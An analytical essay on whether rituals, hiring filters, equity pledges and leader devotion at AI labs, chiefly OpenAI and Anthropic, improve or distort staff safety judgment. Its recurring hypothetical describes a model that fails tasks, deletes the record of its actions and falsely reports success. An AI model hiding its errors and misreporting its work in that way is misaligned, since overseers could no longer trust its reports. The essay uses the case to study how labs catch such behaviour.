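# Do ritual and shared devotion in AI labs sharpen or distort safety judgment?

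## What AI labs do to build commitment, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI lab is an organization that trains large AI models. Several leading labs, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Some of their leaders also believe that AGI could destroy humanity. The labs therefore need staff who will work long hours on a product and also notice and speak up when it becomes dangerous. They use stock and other ordinary corporate means to bind these staff together, along with practices that resemble those of a church or political movement, such as regular addresses by the leader, interviews about a recruit's values, pledges to give wealth away and occasional ceremonies. Insiders and critics disagree about whether these practices make employees more or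 less alert to danger.

### Two scenes

The best-known ceremonies took place at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, often repeated the phrase "feel the AGI", meaning that the company was close to its goal. He led employees in chanting it at the 2022 holiday party, held at the California Academy of Sciences. The following year, at an offsite meeting for the company's leadership, he burned a wooden effigy he had commissioned from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI, one that does not meet a human's objectives. The burning was meant to symbolize OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported both events in The Atlantic in November 2023, in a passage that the newsletter writer Gravestein quotes.

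Sutskever initiated both the chant, which celebrated the arrival of AGI, and the fire, which dramatized what could go wrong with it. Two people familiar with the offsite described the burning to the reporters, and it took place at a gathering of leaders, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary engineers at OpenAI did or felt. Sutskever spoke in similar terms elsewhere in those years. Fortune (2025), drawing on Hao's book *Empire of AI*, recounted that he told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", and assured them that entering it would be optional. This was a remark in a meeting and committed nobody to anything. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, which prompted the essayist Gwern, in *Is OpenAI OK?*, to wonder whether the company had lost its "mojo".

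The second scene, at Anthropic, is current and much less theatrical. Twice a month Dario Amodei, the chief executive, brings a three- or four-page document to a company meeting, talks for an hour about product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry, and answers questions. Staff call the talk a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he at first resisted because it sounded psychedelic. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports this description, which Amodei gave on a podcast. He estimates that he spends up to 40 percent of his time keeping the company's culture good. A large fraction of the staff attends the talks, in person or by video.

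The Washington Post gave a less favorable account in November 2026, after interviewing more than a dozen people who knew the company's ethos, several of them current or former employees. According to the passages that appear in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), Amodei's talks, essays and long memos on Slack, the workplace messaging service, have together established beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious: that AI surpassing humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. Amodei describes the talks as a way of telling staff the truth without corporate padding. Both accounts can be true, because a leader who speaks frankly to several thousand people twice a month can also teach them to share his premises.

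### What the terms mean

A *ritual* is a repeated, scripted group act whose form matters beyond any practical result, such as a chant, a ceremony or a fixed recitation. The OpenAI chant clearly fits this definition. The burning was scripted and symbolic, but it may not meet the requirement of repetition, since the reporters described only one. The Vision Quest is harder to classify. It is repeated and has a settled form, but even an employee who felt nothing would have a reason to attend, to hear company news and question the person in charge. It is closer to a staff meeting that includes a sermon than to a chant, so findings about chanting or moving in unison apply to it only loosely.

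*Shared devotion* is a strong attachment that people hold in common to a mission, an organization or a leader. These are different things to be devoted to, and they can pull apart:

- **The mission.** Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, primarily because they felt OpenAI's leadership was not taking AI safety seriously enough, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. On that account, attachment to a mission took them out of the company.
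- **The organization.** A former Anthropic employee described to the Post a common attitude there: the staff would "put on our capes", be the responsible ones, and gather great power, which was acceptable because responsible people would hold it. The loyalty in that picture attaches to Anthropic in particular, as the right hands.
- **The leader.** "He's more of a religious leader than he is a CEO", one major investor said of Amodei in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, an August 2026 article from the technology news site The Information.

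The distinction matters for safety because employees devoted to the mission have a motive to object when the company strays from it, while those devoted to the leader have a motive to assume that the leader has already thought of the objection. In practice the attachments mix. The Post found that Anthropic's culture centers on a belief that the company "and Amodei" know what is best for the world, and one Vision Quest can strengthen all three attachments in an hour. Psychologists use a narrower term, *organizational identification*, for the degree to which people treat membership of an organization as part of who they are. A person can identify strongly with an employer without having any particular feelings about its chief executive.

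Devotion also varies among staff. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026), who held a junior role at the company from late 2022, remembers a lunch at which someone announced that they were all there because they worried about x-risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A teammate answered that some of them were there because the technology was cool. Vendrov remembers an awkward pause, after which the first speaker nodded and the subject changed.

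*Safety judgment* is a group's ability to notice a danger, weigh it correctly, report it and act on it. A lab could do well at one and badly at another. For example, its researchers might spot a dangerous capability early, but its executives might still release the model. Reporting depends on *voice*, which means raising a concern or objection inside an organization; the opposite is silence. One person close to Amodei told The Information that staff can argue with him in Slack and that he answers in good faith, as a peer. The former employee who spoke to the Post about capes asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation from the company. The two reports are compatible, because the former employee feared retaliation for speaking to a newspaper, not for objecting to a manager.

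Group judgment can fail in several ways. *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis's term, refers to poor group decisions that result when a drive for agreement crowds out criticism. Some members have doubts but don't voice them, so inviting dissent can help. A *shared blind spot* is a false assumption that everyone in a group holds. Because nobody doubts it, neither inviting dissent nor adding similar members will correct it unless someone arrives from outside with a different view. For example, if the belief that AI will inevitably surpass humans were false, it would be a shared blind spot in a lab where everyone held it. *Normalization of deviance*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. A *high-reliability organization*, by contrast, runs a dangerous technology with far fewer serious accidents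 than its hazards would suggest.

### Kanter's six mechanisms

The most useful scheme for sorting the labs' practices comes from the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter's study of communes. She used archives to study nineteenth-century American utopian communities, compared them with the communes of the 1960s, and asked why some lasted longer than others. Her 1972 book *Commitment and Community*, which the podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes, set out six *commitment mechanisms*, practices that tie members to a group. She linked sacrifice and investment to instrumental commitment (a member benefits from staying), renunciation and communion to affective commitment (a member cares about the others), and mortification and transcendence to moral commitment (a member accepts the group's demands as right).

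| Mechanism | Definition | Nearest practice at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Giving up something valuable as the price of belonging | Pledges to donate equity |
| Investment | Putting in time or property that a member would lose by leaving | Stock awards |
| Renunciation | Giving up outside ties that compete with the group | Secrecy rules, a partial fit |
| Communion | Sharing gatherings, work and symbols until members think of themselves as a "we" | The chant, the vision talks, the name "Ants" |
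| Mortification | Opening the private self to the group's judgment and correction | The culture interview, a weak fit |
| Transcendence | Feeling part of something larger, through a doctrine or a leader with special authority | The chief executive's essays and memos |

Commune members often lived together and handed over their property, while an engineer at an AI lab goes home in the evening and can take a job with a competitor. Any lab practice is therefore likely to be a weaker version of what Kanter described, and some of the matches in the table are loose.

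### Money given up and money at stake

Vendrov's account contains the clearest case of sacrifice. While he was deciding whether to join, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He said yes, though he could not tell whether the job offer depended on his answer.

Such a pledge may be what economists and biologists call a *costly signal*, an act that shows commitment because it is too burdensome to be worth doing without it. Vendrov's uncertainty weakens the signal. If recruits suspect that a yes secures the job, those who care only about the job will also say yes, and the recruiter learns little. A pledge also costs nothing until the donor hands over the money. The sums are now so large that donors could stay rich even after giving most of their wealth away. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell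 rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) put the average employee's stake at more than $40 million at the price of Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing. Someone who gave away two-thirds of that would keep over $13 million. Fore put Amodei's wealth at above $25 billion, and Amodei has repeatedly pledged to donate 80 percent of it. These would be large gifts, but a commune's entry terms might have left a member poor.

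Early Anthropic was also somewhat austere, at least in words, though Vendrov records that the office kitchen stocked the best croissants in the country. He also records that the day after the company brought in a sushi chef for an evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that the experience had made him uncomfortable. The co-founder said they were not there to get rich and eat caviar, and that he would have preferred rice and beans.

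Investment, in Kanter's sense, commits members through what they would lose by leaving. Stock does this while it is tied to continued employment. By Fore's figures, an estimated 598 non-founder employees became worth more than $100 million each. But stock ties people to the company rather than to its mission. Employees whose fortunes depend on the share price have reason to stay and to dislike bad news, whatever they believe about AI. The tie may weaken after the company goes public, since employees who own their shares outright can leave and keep them.

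### Who gets in

Anthropic asks candidates directly about this conflict between money and mission. All of them have a culture interview with an employee nominated by the company. One applicant told Axios' *Scoop*, published in August 2026, about being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could hurt revenue. A former employee said the questions differ because the company suggests them to interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Candidates also have to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they dealt with it.

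Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, has said that the interview has existed "since day one", and the Post found that early recruits went through it even for back-office and policy jobs. The stock question seems to be newer. Two former employees told Axios that it was not part of the process in their time, and candidates reported being asked it in 2025 in posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees. By then staff had a real prospect of becoming rich, and Axios reported that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer staff were joining for the right reasons.

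The interview question about the stock going to zero is a weak filter because the right answer is easy to give. Some candidates for jobs at AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews. The question may also remove frank applicants along with greedy ones. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Anthropic also has a check that is harder to rehearse. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that its recruiters contact many candidates' former colleagues and friends to ask about their character. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through this stage unscathed.

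In a text message that the Post saw, an Anthropic hiring manager described the interview to an unsuccessful candidate as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. The widely repeated line reads like a joke between acquaintances. It is better evidence that staff know how the process looks than of what the process does.

The interview is also the closest thing at a lab to mortification, because a stranger examines the candidate's conscience and can reject the candidate based on what they find. But the interview happens once, before the candidate joins, while some nineteenth-century communes held sessions of mutual criticism among members for years. Meyer reports in *Mission as Management* that many employees inside the company keep a Slack notebook where they post hopes, fears and stray thoughts for colleagues to read. This is self-disclosure, but nothing in Meyer's description suggests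 that colleagues judge what is posted.

### Secrecy, belonging and doctrine

Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco has no sign outside. When Lewis-Kraus visited for his New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*, outsiders could enter only two of the company's ten floors, and someone escorted him to the bathroom. A placard at the exit reminded employees to hide their badges. New hires learned of a near-total ban on branded merchandise. During Vendrov's time there, an FBI agent came to an all-hands meeting to warn staff that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them. After a strange late-night phone call about AI with someone outside the company, Vendrov considered reporting the call to Anthropic's security team, though he could not recall giving away any secrets.

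Rules like these partly cut employees off from outsiders, since they cannot discuss their work freely, and The Information described a "bunkerlike mentality" at the company. But this falls well short of renunciation as Kanter meant it, because none of these accounts describes Anthropic asking anyone to give up friends or family. The rules also have a practical purpose, since people sometimes stand outside the office with telephoto lenses. The ban on merchandise even works against group feeling, because it takes away the hoodie that technology workers usually recognize each other by.

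A similar pattern existed earlier at OpenAI. When Amodei ran its safety team, the team kept many of its code repositories and Slack channels private, although the company was used to sharing everything. A former OpenAI leader told The Information that "the safety team felt like a priesthood". Restricting access in this way reduces the risk of theft, but it can weaken safety judgment because fewer people can check the work.

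Amodei also tells people who accept an offer from Anthropic to write to the companies they turned down and explain that they chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He says he wants to push competitors into copying the practice, and that after five such letters the other company gets "really sick of it". The letters may also strengthen new hires' commitment to Anthropic, though he does not mention this effect. Someone who has just told a rejected employer in writing why Anthropic is more responsible has taken a public position that would be awkward to reverse.

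Communion is the easiest mechanism to find. Staff call themselves "Ants", after the first letters of the company's name, and gather for the Vision Quests. Early employees already had much in common when they joined. Nolan reports that most came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to work out where their money and effort will help others most. They also shared an opponent. Someone who talked often with the co-founders in the first months recalled grown adults saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would bring about the end of the world, and called this "an incredibly productive rallying cry". A ceremony for a retired AI model would also count as communion if a lab held it for its own staff, but not if outside fans organized it, because that would be evidence about the model's users rather than about how the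 lab binds its employees.

Most of the material for transcendence is written. In a 2022 internal memo, Amodei put the chance that AGI would lead to the "destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30 percent, and he wrote that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A former employee told The Information that staff saw the work as a "once-in-a-civilization opportunity". The Chinese-language 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a hostile retelling of the Post's story, reports that Anthropic sends candidates two of Amodei's long essays as required reading before the culture interview. If that is right, people encounter the doctrine before they are hired, but the article's tone is a reason to treat this detail with caution.

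Much of the religious vocabulary in these accounts comes from observers. An investor said "religious leader", a former OpenAI executive said "priesthood", and a journalist called the Vision Quest a "pulpit". Anthropic's founders would presumably reply that believing in a 20 percent chance of catastrophe justifies some solemnity. Unlike most religious doctrines, the memo gives a probability, which readers can dispute and later evidence can change.

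### Where the record is thin

Most of the detailed reporting concerns Anthropic and the OpenAI of 2022 and 2023, and its timing helps explain why. The Atlantic published Hao and Warzel's article within days of the OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman. Willison (2023), who linked to it on November 20, thought it strongly supported the theory that the crisis grew out of disagreements over commercial speed and safety research. The Post's account of Anthropic appeared within days of the company's stock market listing. Events like these prompt reporters to seek out former employees. Reporters have not described ceremonies and culture at Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta or today's OpenAI in comparable detail, so the lack of a famous chant at Google DeepMind is poor evidence that its staff are less devoted.

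Palazzolo wrote that Anthropic has "perhaps" the most ideologically devoted employees of any model developer, and that some researchers call it "cultish". She reported that all the labs test technical skill, but at most firms the behavioral interview is a quick check that the candidate can get along with others, while at Anthropic it carries more weight and focuses more on ethics. This is a reporter's impression from talking to candidates and researchers, not a measurement of devotion across companies.

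Even the evidence about Anthropic comes from periods when the company was very different. Vendrov joined an office of about forty people and warns that his memories cover one junior employee's experience over a few months and overrepresent the emotionally intense moments. Anthropic had 2,500 employees by February 2026 and more than 5,000 by the November listing. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

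## The case that shared devotion sharpens safety judgment

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Defenders of intense lab cultures infer from this that a lab's safety depends partly on the character of its staff. They give four reasons why shared devotion helps: demanding commitments keep out people who would trade safety for money, shared premises let staff act on danger without waiting for orders, a safety mission gives standing to anyone who invokes it to object, and people who care more look harder for problems.

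Suppose a researcher is running the last tests on a new model a week before its launch. In three of 200 runs, the model fails its task, deletes the record of what it did and reports success. The test software may be faulty, or the model may have learned to hide its mistakes, and finding out will take two weeks. Customers are waiting for the launch, and nobody else has seen the result.

### Keeping out people who came for the money

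The researcher could leave the three runs out of her report. Defenders say a lab guards against this by hiring people who wouldn't. When a recruiter asks recruits to pledge most of their equity, or an interviewer asks how they would feel if the stock went to zero for the sake of safety, the job becomes less attractive to people who want to be rich but loses little appeal for those who already planned to give the money away. If enough of the people who want to be rich go elsewhere, the researcher probably cares about more than the share price, and so do the manager and engineers who would have to accept a delay.

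The filter should also make colleagues trust each other. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that everyone at Anthropic has "faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". He said that people at some other AI companies backstab each other to get ahead. A researcher with that faith can show colleagues a result she only half understands, because she doesn't expect anyone to use it against her.

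### Acting without waiting for orders

The organizational theorist Karl Weick gave this part of the case its academic basis in his 1987 paper *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*. He began with the problem that complex and dangerous technologies produce surprises headquarters cannot foresee, so the people closest to the trouble need freedom to act. But their actions affect one another, so those actions also need to be consistent. Managers can get consistency from rules and supervision, but supervision is slow, and rules cover only the situations their writers imagined.

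Weick's answer was to centralize the premises and decentralize the action. An organization first teaches its members the same assumptions and values. It can then let them decide on the spot, because people who reason from the same premises will reach roughly the decision headquarters would have, even when nobody is watching. A manager who delegates before teaching the premises gets inconsistent decisions. Weick drew his examples from air traffic control and NASA, and researchers have since looked for the same pattern on aircraft carriers and submarines. *Managing the Unexpected*, a 2001 book by Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, adds that reliable systems let decisions "migrate" to whoever has the expertise, especially when events move fast, according to an adaptation on the website of the Finnish agency Traficom.

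Suppose everyone at the lab in the example accepts that a launch must wait until somebody explains any sign of deception. The researcher asks the engineer in charge of the release to hold it, and he agrees that evening because he would have done the same. At a lab without that shared premise, she sends a memo to her superiors and waits. The memo might get only a brief reading. Amodei told Patel he worries that the most consequential decision of all will be one where someone comes into his office with half a page of text and gives him two minutes to choose between two options. A lab where staff can settle most cases well among themselves depends less on what its chief executive decides in two minutes.

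Read as a whole, however, Weick's article recommends a few firmly shared premises about safety and a good deal of difference in everything else. The premises have to be about safety, because a shared belief that Claude might be conscious, or that the United States must stay ahead of China, would not help anyone decide what to do about three strange test runs. *Doing No Harm*, a later article on hospitals by Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, describes a culture of safety as one that singles out "safety-relevant premises". Weick also held that an organization must make its people as varied and complex as the system they run, because people who think alike will miss the same problems.

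### Objecting in the name of the mission

In most companies, an employee who wants to delay a launch is asking colleagues to give up money for the benefit of strangers, and she can look disloyal. If the company's stated purpose is safety, she can present the delay as loyalty and quote the chief executive in support. Before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amodei promised in a short speech that the company would control how fast it trains and releases its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Post's report in Slashdot. If a researcher finds three runs in which the model deleted its own record, she can paste that sentence into Slack, and her manager has to explain why it doesn't apply. He may have a good explanation, but he has to give it in front of people who joined because of promises like this one. This works only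 if the staff are more devoted to the mission than to Amodei or the company.

### Looking harder

The researcher had to find the three runs before she could report them. Safety testing has no natural end, since a tester can always try another prompt or read another hundred transcripts. Her manager can't easily tell how hard she looked, because a short search and a thorough one may both find nothing. Pay and supervision work poorly when the employer can't observe effort, so the lab has to rely on her wanting to know the answer. Someone who believes the model could kill people has a reason to read the 200th transcript as carefully as the first.

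Weick observed that people get little credit for reliability because nothing happens when a reliable organization does its job. He therefore recommended that organizations praise reliability openly. A lab with a strong safety mission can do this more easily than one that celebrates only launches, but it still needs leaders who will thank a researcher for raising a concern that delays work by two weeks and turns out to come from faulty test software. If colleagues tease her about it for months, she will be less eager to look for problems next time.

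### Amodei's account of culture and the race to the top

Amodei's reasons for spending a third or more of his time on culture are close to Weick's. He told Patel that in a company of 2,500 people he could no longer be involved in every detail of training and launching models and building products. Working on culture was "very leveraged", meaning that an hour spent on it affected many decisions he would never see. He speaks to the whole company because a message loses something when managers pass it down "six levels deep". When internal surveys show that people are worried about something, he writes about it on Slack. He thinks he can be unfiltered with employees because the company tries to hire people it trusts.

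He expects this to produce a staff who are "on the same page about the mission" and who debate how best to accomplish it. This is close to Weick's division between central premises and local action, but the debate he expects is only about means. An employee who thinks the mission itself is mistaken would have to dispute what everyone is supposed to agree on.

The mission also includes a theory about competition. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized Anthropic's response to the backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered him on X on October 21. The two men exchanged lists of the company's costly and disputed decisions, but Amodei rested his defense on the "race to the top", his argument that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing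 that a company can build AI responsibly. He added that this works far better if the company is at the frontier, meaning among those with the most capable models.

This theory gives employees who are attached to the mission a reason to be attached to the company too. A person who fears AI can work long hours to make Claude more successful and believe that each success pushes rivals to be more careful. Some people who otherwise oppose the company give the theory some support. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and calls that plan deeply flawed. But CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That would be an important achievement, but Anthropic's staff could improve rivals' practices and still misjudge their own model.

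The race to the top also makes the researcher's objection less likely to succeed. If a place at the frontier makes the whole industry safer, a two-week delay reduces safety as well as revenue, and her manager can argue for launching on time in the name of the same mission. She is still better placed than she would be at a company with no interest in safety, but she and her manager can both quote Amodei. He would answer that Anthropic has often accepted delays and lost business for the sake of safety.

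His reply to Calvin gives employees who read it some reason to think that their own criticism will be tolerated. He conceded that the company had made mistakes and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism basically every day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, welcomed the directness of the reply. He finds the company frustrating and judges its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

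### "Argue with Dario"

Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, appeared on the Lenny's Newsletter podcast episode *Head of Growth (Anthropic)* in spring 2026. He said that he encourages employees to "argue with Dario" and that staff openly dispute the chief executive's remarks on Slack, according to Digital Today, which drew on a Business Insider report. In the example, the researcher could post her three runs in her Slack notebook, where a colleague on another team might recognize the fault. Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* describes how the long exchanges on Slack form an archive of the company's debates, so she could also search there for earlier arguments about similar results.

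Avasare's claim is credible as a description of manners. A person close to Amodei also told The Information that he argues with staff as a peer. But Avasare runs growth, not safety, and he was presenting his employer to a large audience of potential recruits. Encouraging people to argue is also different from changing course when they are right, and the report of his remarks gives no case in which an employee changed Amodei's mind. *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), ifeng's translation of The Information's profile, reports that some investors complained that Amodei doesn't seem to listen even to experienced technology leaders, including on serious threats such as the company's clash with the Pentagon. Defenders could count this in his favor, since a chief executive who ignores investors may be more willing to lose money for safety. The investors' complaints are poor evidence either way about how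 he responds to a researcher with a test result.

Vendrov offers better evidence, because he was a junior employee with doubts. Within weeks of joining Anthropic, he suspected that its alignment research, its work on making AI do what people intend, would not carry over to more powerful systems. But he found the leadership "very responsive to criticism" and knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much, so he told himself to be more open-minded and suppressed his doubts. In December he still had a gut feeling that the company was not doing what mattered. He could not win any of the arguments, and he concluded that he had to work harder and find stronger evidence. Nobody silenced him, yet in a culture that settles questions by argument, a person with a vague but correct worry can lose to someone quicker and better informed, and then hold the worry back until there is proof. The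 researcher with three odd runs is in a similar position, because she cannot yet prove anything. She needs colleagues who will delay a launch because of a suspicion, and being invited to argue with the chief executive does not guarantee that she has them.

### Where the filter leaks

The filter is the weakest of the four steps because an applicant can pass it by saying the right thing. A pledge may not bind the person who makes it. For example, the Chinese business site Huxiu noted after the listing that the promise to donate 80 percent of equity is revocable.

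Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all applicants would protect safety at their own expense. If 90 percent of these committed applicants and 80 percent of the others give the right answer, committed people make up only 53 percent of those who pass. Suppose the lab instead requires a sacrifice, such as a salary far below the market rate, that 90 percent of the committed but only 20 percent of the others will accept. Committed people then make up 82 percent of those who accept. Anthropic's offer has become more attractive to the uncommitted as the value of its stock has risen.

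Even a filter that nobody could fake would select for belief as well as integrity. A candidate who could calmly watch the stock go to zero for safety's sake probably already thinks that AI could be catastrophic and that Anthropic would stop at the right moment. An equally honest candidate who thinks nobody should build such systems may never apply, and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated may give an answer the interviewer dislikes. The researcher's integrity will lead her to report the three runs, but her beliefs will affect how she interprets them. If everyone at the lab is convinced that a careful company's flawed model is safer than a careless rival's, they may all decide in good faith to fix the problem after launch.

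The defenders' best reply is that an imperfect filter is still worth having. A lab that hired on skill alone would get more people who came for money or prestige, and they would have their own convenient beliefs about whether launches are safe. Believing that AI is dangerous is also useful for someone whose job is to look for danger. And a lab doesn't need every employee to be brave. Suppose ten people see the three runs and each has a 10 percent chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the filter raises each person's chance to 20 percent, the chance of at least one objection rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

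This calculation assumes that the ten people decide independently. That is reasonable if greed or timidity keeps them quiet, since some people are greedier or more timid than others, but not if they all stay quiet because of the same mistaken belief. In the extreme case, where either all ten would object or none would, the chance of hearing an objection is back to 20 percent, however many people see the result.

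Defenders can answer that shared belief has not stopped devoted people from breaking with their labs. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns and spoke to protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing, as Nolan reports. Both departures suggest that people who join a lab out of concern about AI will act on that concern, though once they resign they can no longer delay a launch from inside.

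## The case that shared devotion distorts safety judgment

Critics of intense lab cultures usually accept that these cultures attract sincere people, and some critics used to be among them. They think this sincerity is part of the problem. Someone who believes their lab is the safest has an unselfish reason to want it ahead of its competitors, and can excuse a lot to keep it there. If all their colleagues believe the same thing, they may never notice they are making excuses.

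Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) is the fullest account by an insider. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train Claude to use a computer, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He quit about three months before publishing the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He has since had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs and with people in AI safety and the media.

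### How staying ahead becomes a duty

Zarkesh grants Anthropic's founding premise, that the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He believes that the company selects for altruistic staff and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, altruism becomes a reason to keep it ahead, and safety compromises that help it stay ahead become easier to justify.

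Suppose two labs are racing, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Staff at one lab think the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if they win and 20 percent if their rival does, so they put the overall risk at 15 percent. Skipping a round of tests would raise the risk from their own system to 12 percent but raise their chance of winning to 80 percent. By their estimate, the overall risk would fall to 13.6 percent (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 20), so skipping the tests looks safer. But if the rival is as careful as they are, skipping the tests raises the overall risk from 10 percent to 11.6 percent. And if the rival's staff reason the same way and skip their tests too, the race is even again and both systems are more dangerous.

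Zarkesh sees this kind of reasoning in the company's history. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, then adopted a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time it came to favor pushing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He adds that Anthropic removed a commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities progress under certain conditions, and that it reversed a decision to drop "zero data retention", under which it does not store what business customers send to Claude. He gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked the company falling behind.

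The former employee who told the Post that Anthropic's staff would "put on our capes" described the same step from virtue to power. Slashdot quotes the end of the remark: "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power." This reasoning has no stopping point, because it treats every gain in power as a success and never as a warning. CA23 lists among the arguments for Anthropic's strategy the idea that modern humans are not very moral, which could plausibly motivate the company to accrue power. The columnist Matthew d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, calls the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality". The former employee called the attitude pervasive, but the remark is one anonymous person's caricature of former colleagues, so it is better evidence that the attitude exists than of how many people hold it.

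Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a different criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He observes that leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares is unsure whether that makes the work moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes it on has a greater duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, a lab that feels trapped in a race should be judged by how hard it tries to end the race, and he thinks Anthropic falls short.

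He cites as an example a television interview in September 2026. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this claim almost immediately. But an evasive answer on television is little evidence of what Amodei tells his staff, with whom he has been blunt about the danger.

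Defenders can reply that the calculation may be correct. If the rival is twice as dangerous, a careful lab should want to win, and the staff's agreement about this doesn't make it false. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still calls its models "obviously" less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. Zarkesh also grants that a competitive position has value because it lets Anthropic influence the rest of the industry. But Mowshowitz points out that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. The calculation also depends on how accurately the staff judge their rivals.

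### Why rivals have to look bad

Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's devotion distorts this estimate. Much of the company's justification for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, and he worries that this gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI. A more charitable view of them would make Anthropic's own acceleration harder to defend on safety grounds. In the invented example, the case for skipping the tests depends entirely on the gap between 10 and 20 percent, so anyone who argues that the rival is safer than colleagues suppose is also arguing that skipping them was a mistake.

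His main example is OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Labs guard this information closely because it shows how fast they are improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and he thinks it could help labs agree on a shared way to pace development. Amodei then published an essay on pacing, which Zarkesh found dismissive of the disclosure. According to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), the 4,033-word essay gave the disclosure one sentence, which praised it as a step toward a yardstick for capabilities.

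A low opinion of a rival can also lead people to discount evidence that should change it. An employee might think there is a one-in-five chance that OpenAI is sincere about safety, and that a sincere company would be twice as likely as an insincere one to publish such data. The disclosure should raise that employee's estimate to one in three. Another employee also starts at one in five but assumes that an insincere company would publish just as readily, for the publicity, so the estimate stays the same. Someone who interprets every gesture this way can never find out that a rival has changed.

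Zarkesh thinks the distrust also undermines the race to the top, which depends on other labs copying Anthropic's example. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), relaying a Business Insider report on the letter, reports him saying that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you meant to influence. He called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, but did not realize then that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies. Amodei could answer that competitors don't have to like Anthropic to copy it, because they also want to please customers and recruits. That argument is stronger for safety practices that customers or recruits can see than for an agreement to slow down, which requires each lab to trust the others to keep it.

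A motive for distrusting OpenAI is not evidence that the distrust is mistaken. Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI from working there. Zarkesh himself concedes that OpenAI may favor a pacing rule based on perplexity because it would suit its competitive position, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Amodei's single sentence of measured praise may therefore have been a fair response. It is weak evidence of bias in any case, since he was writing mainly about his own proposals.

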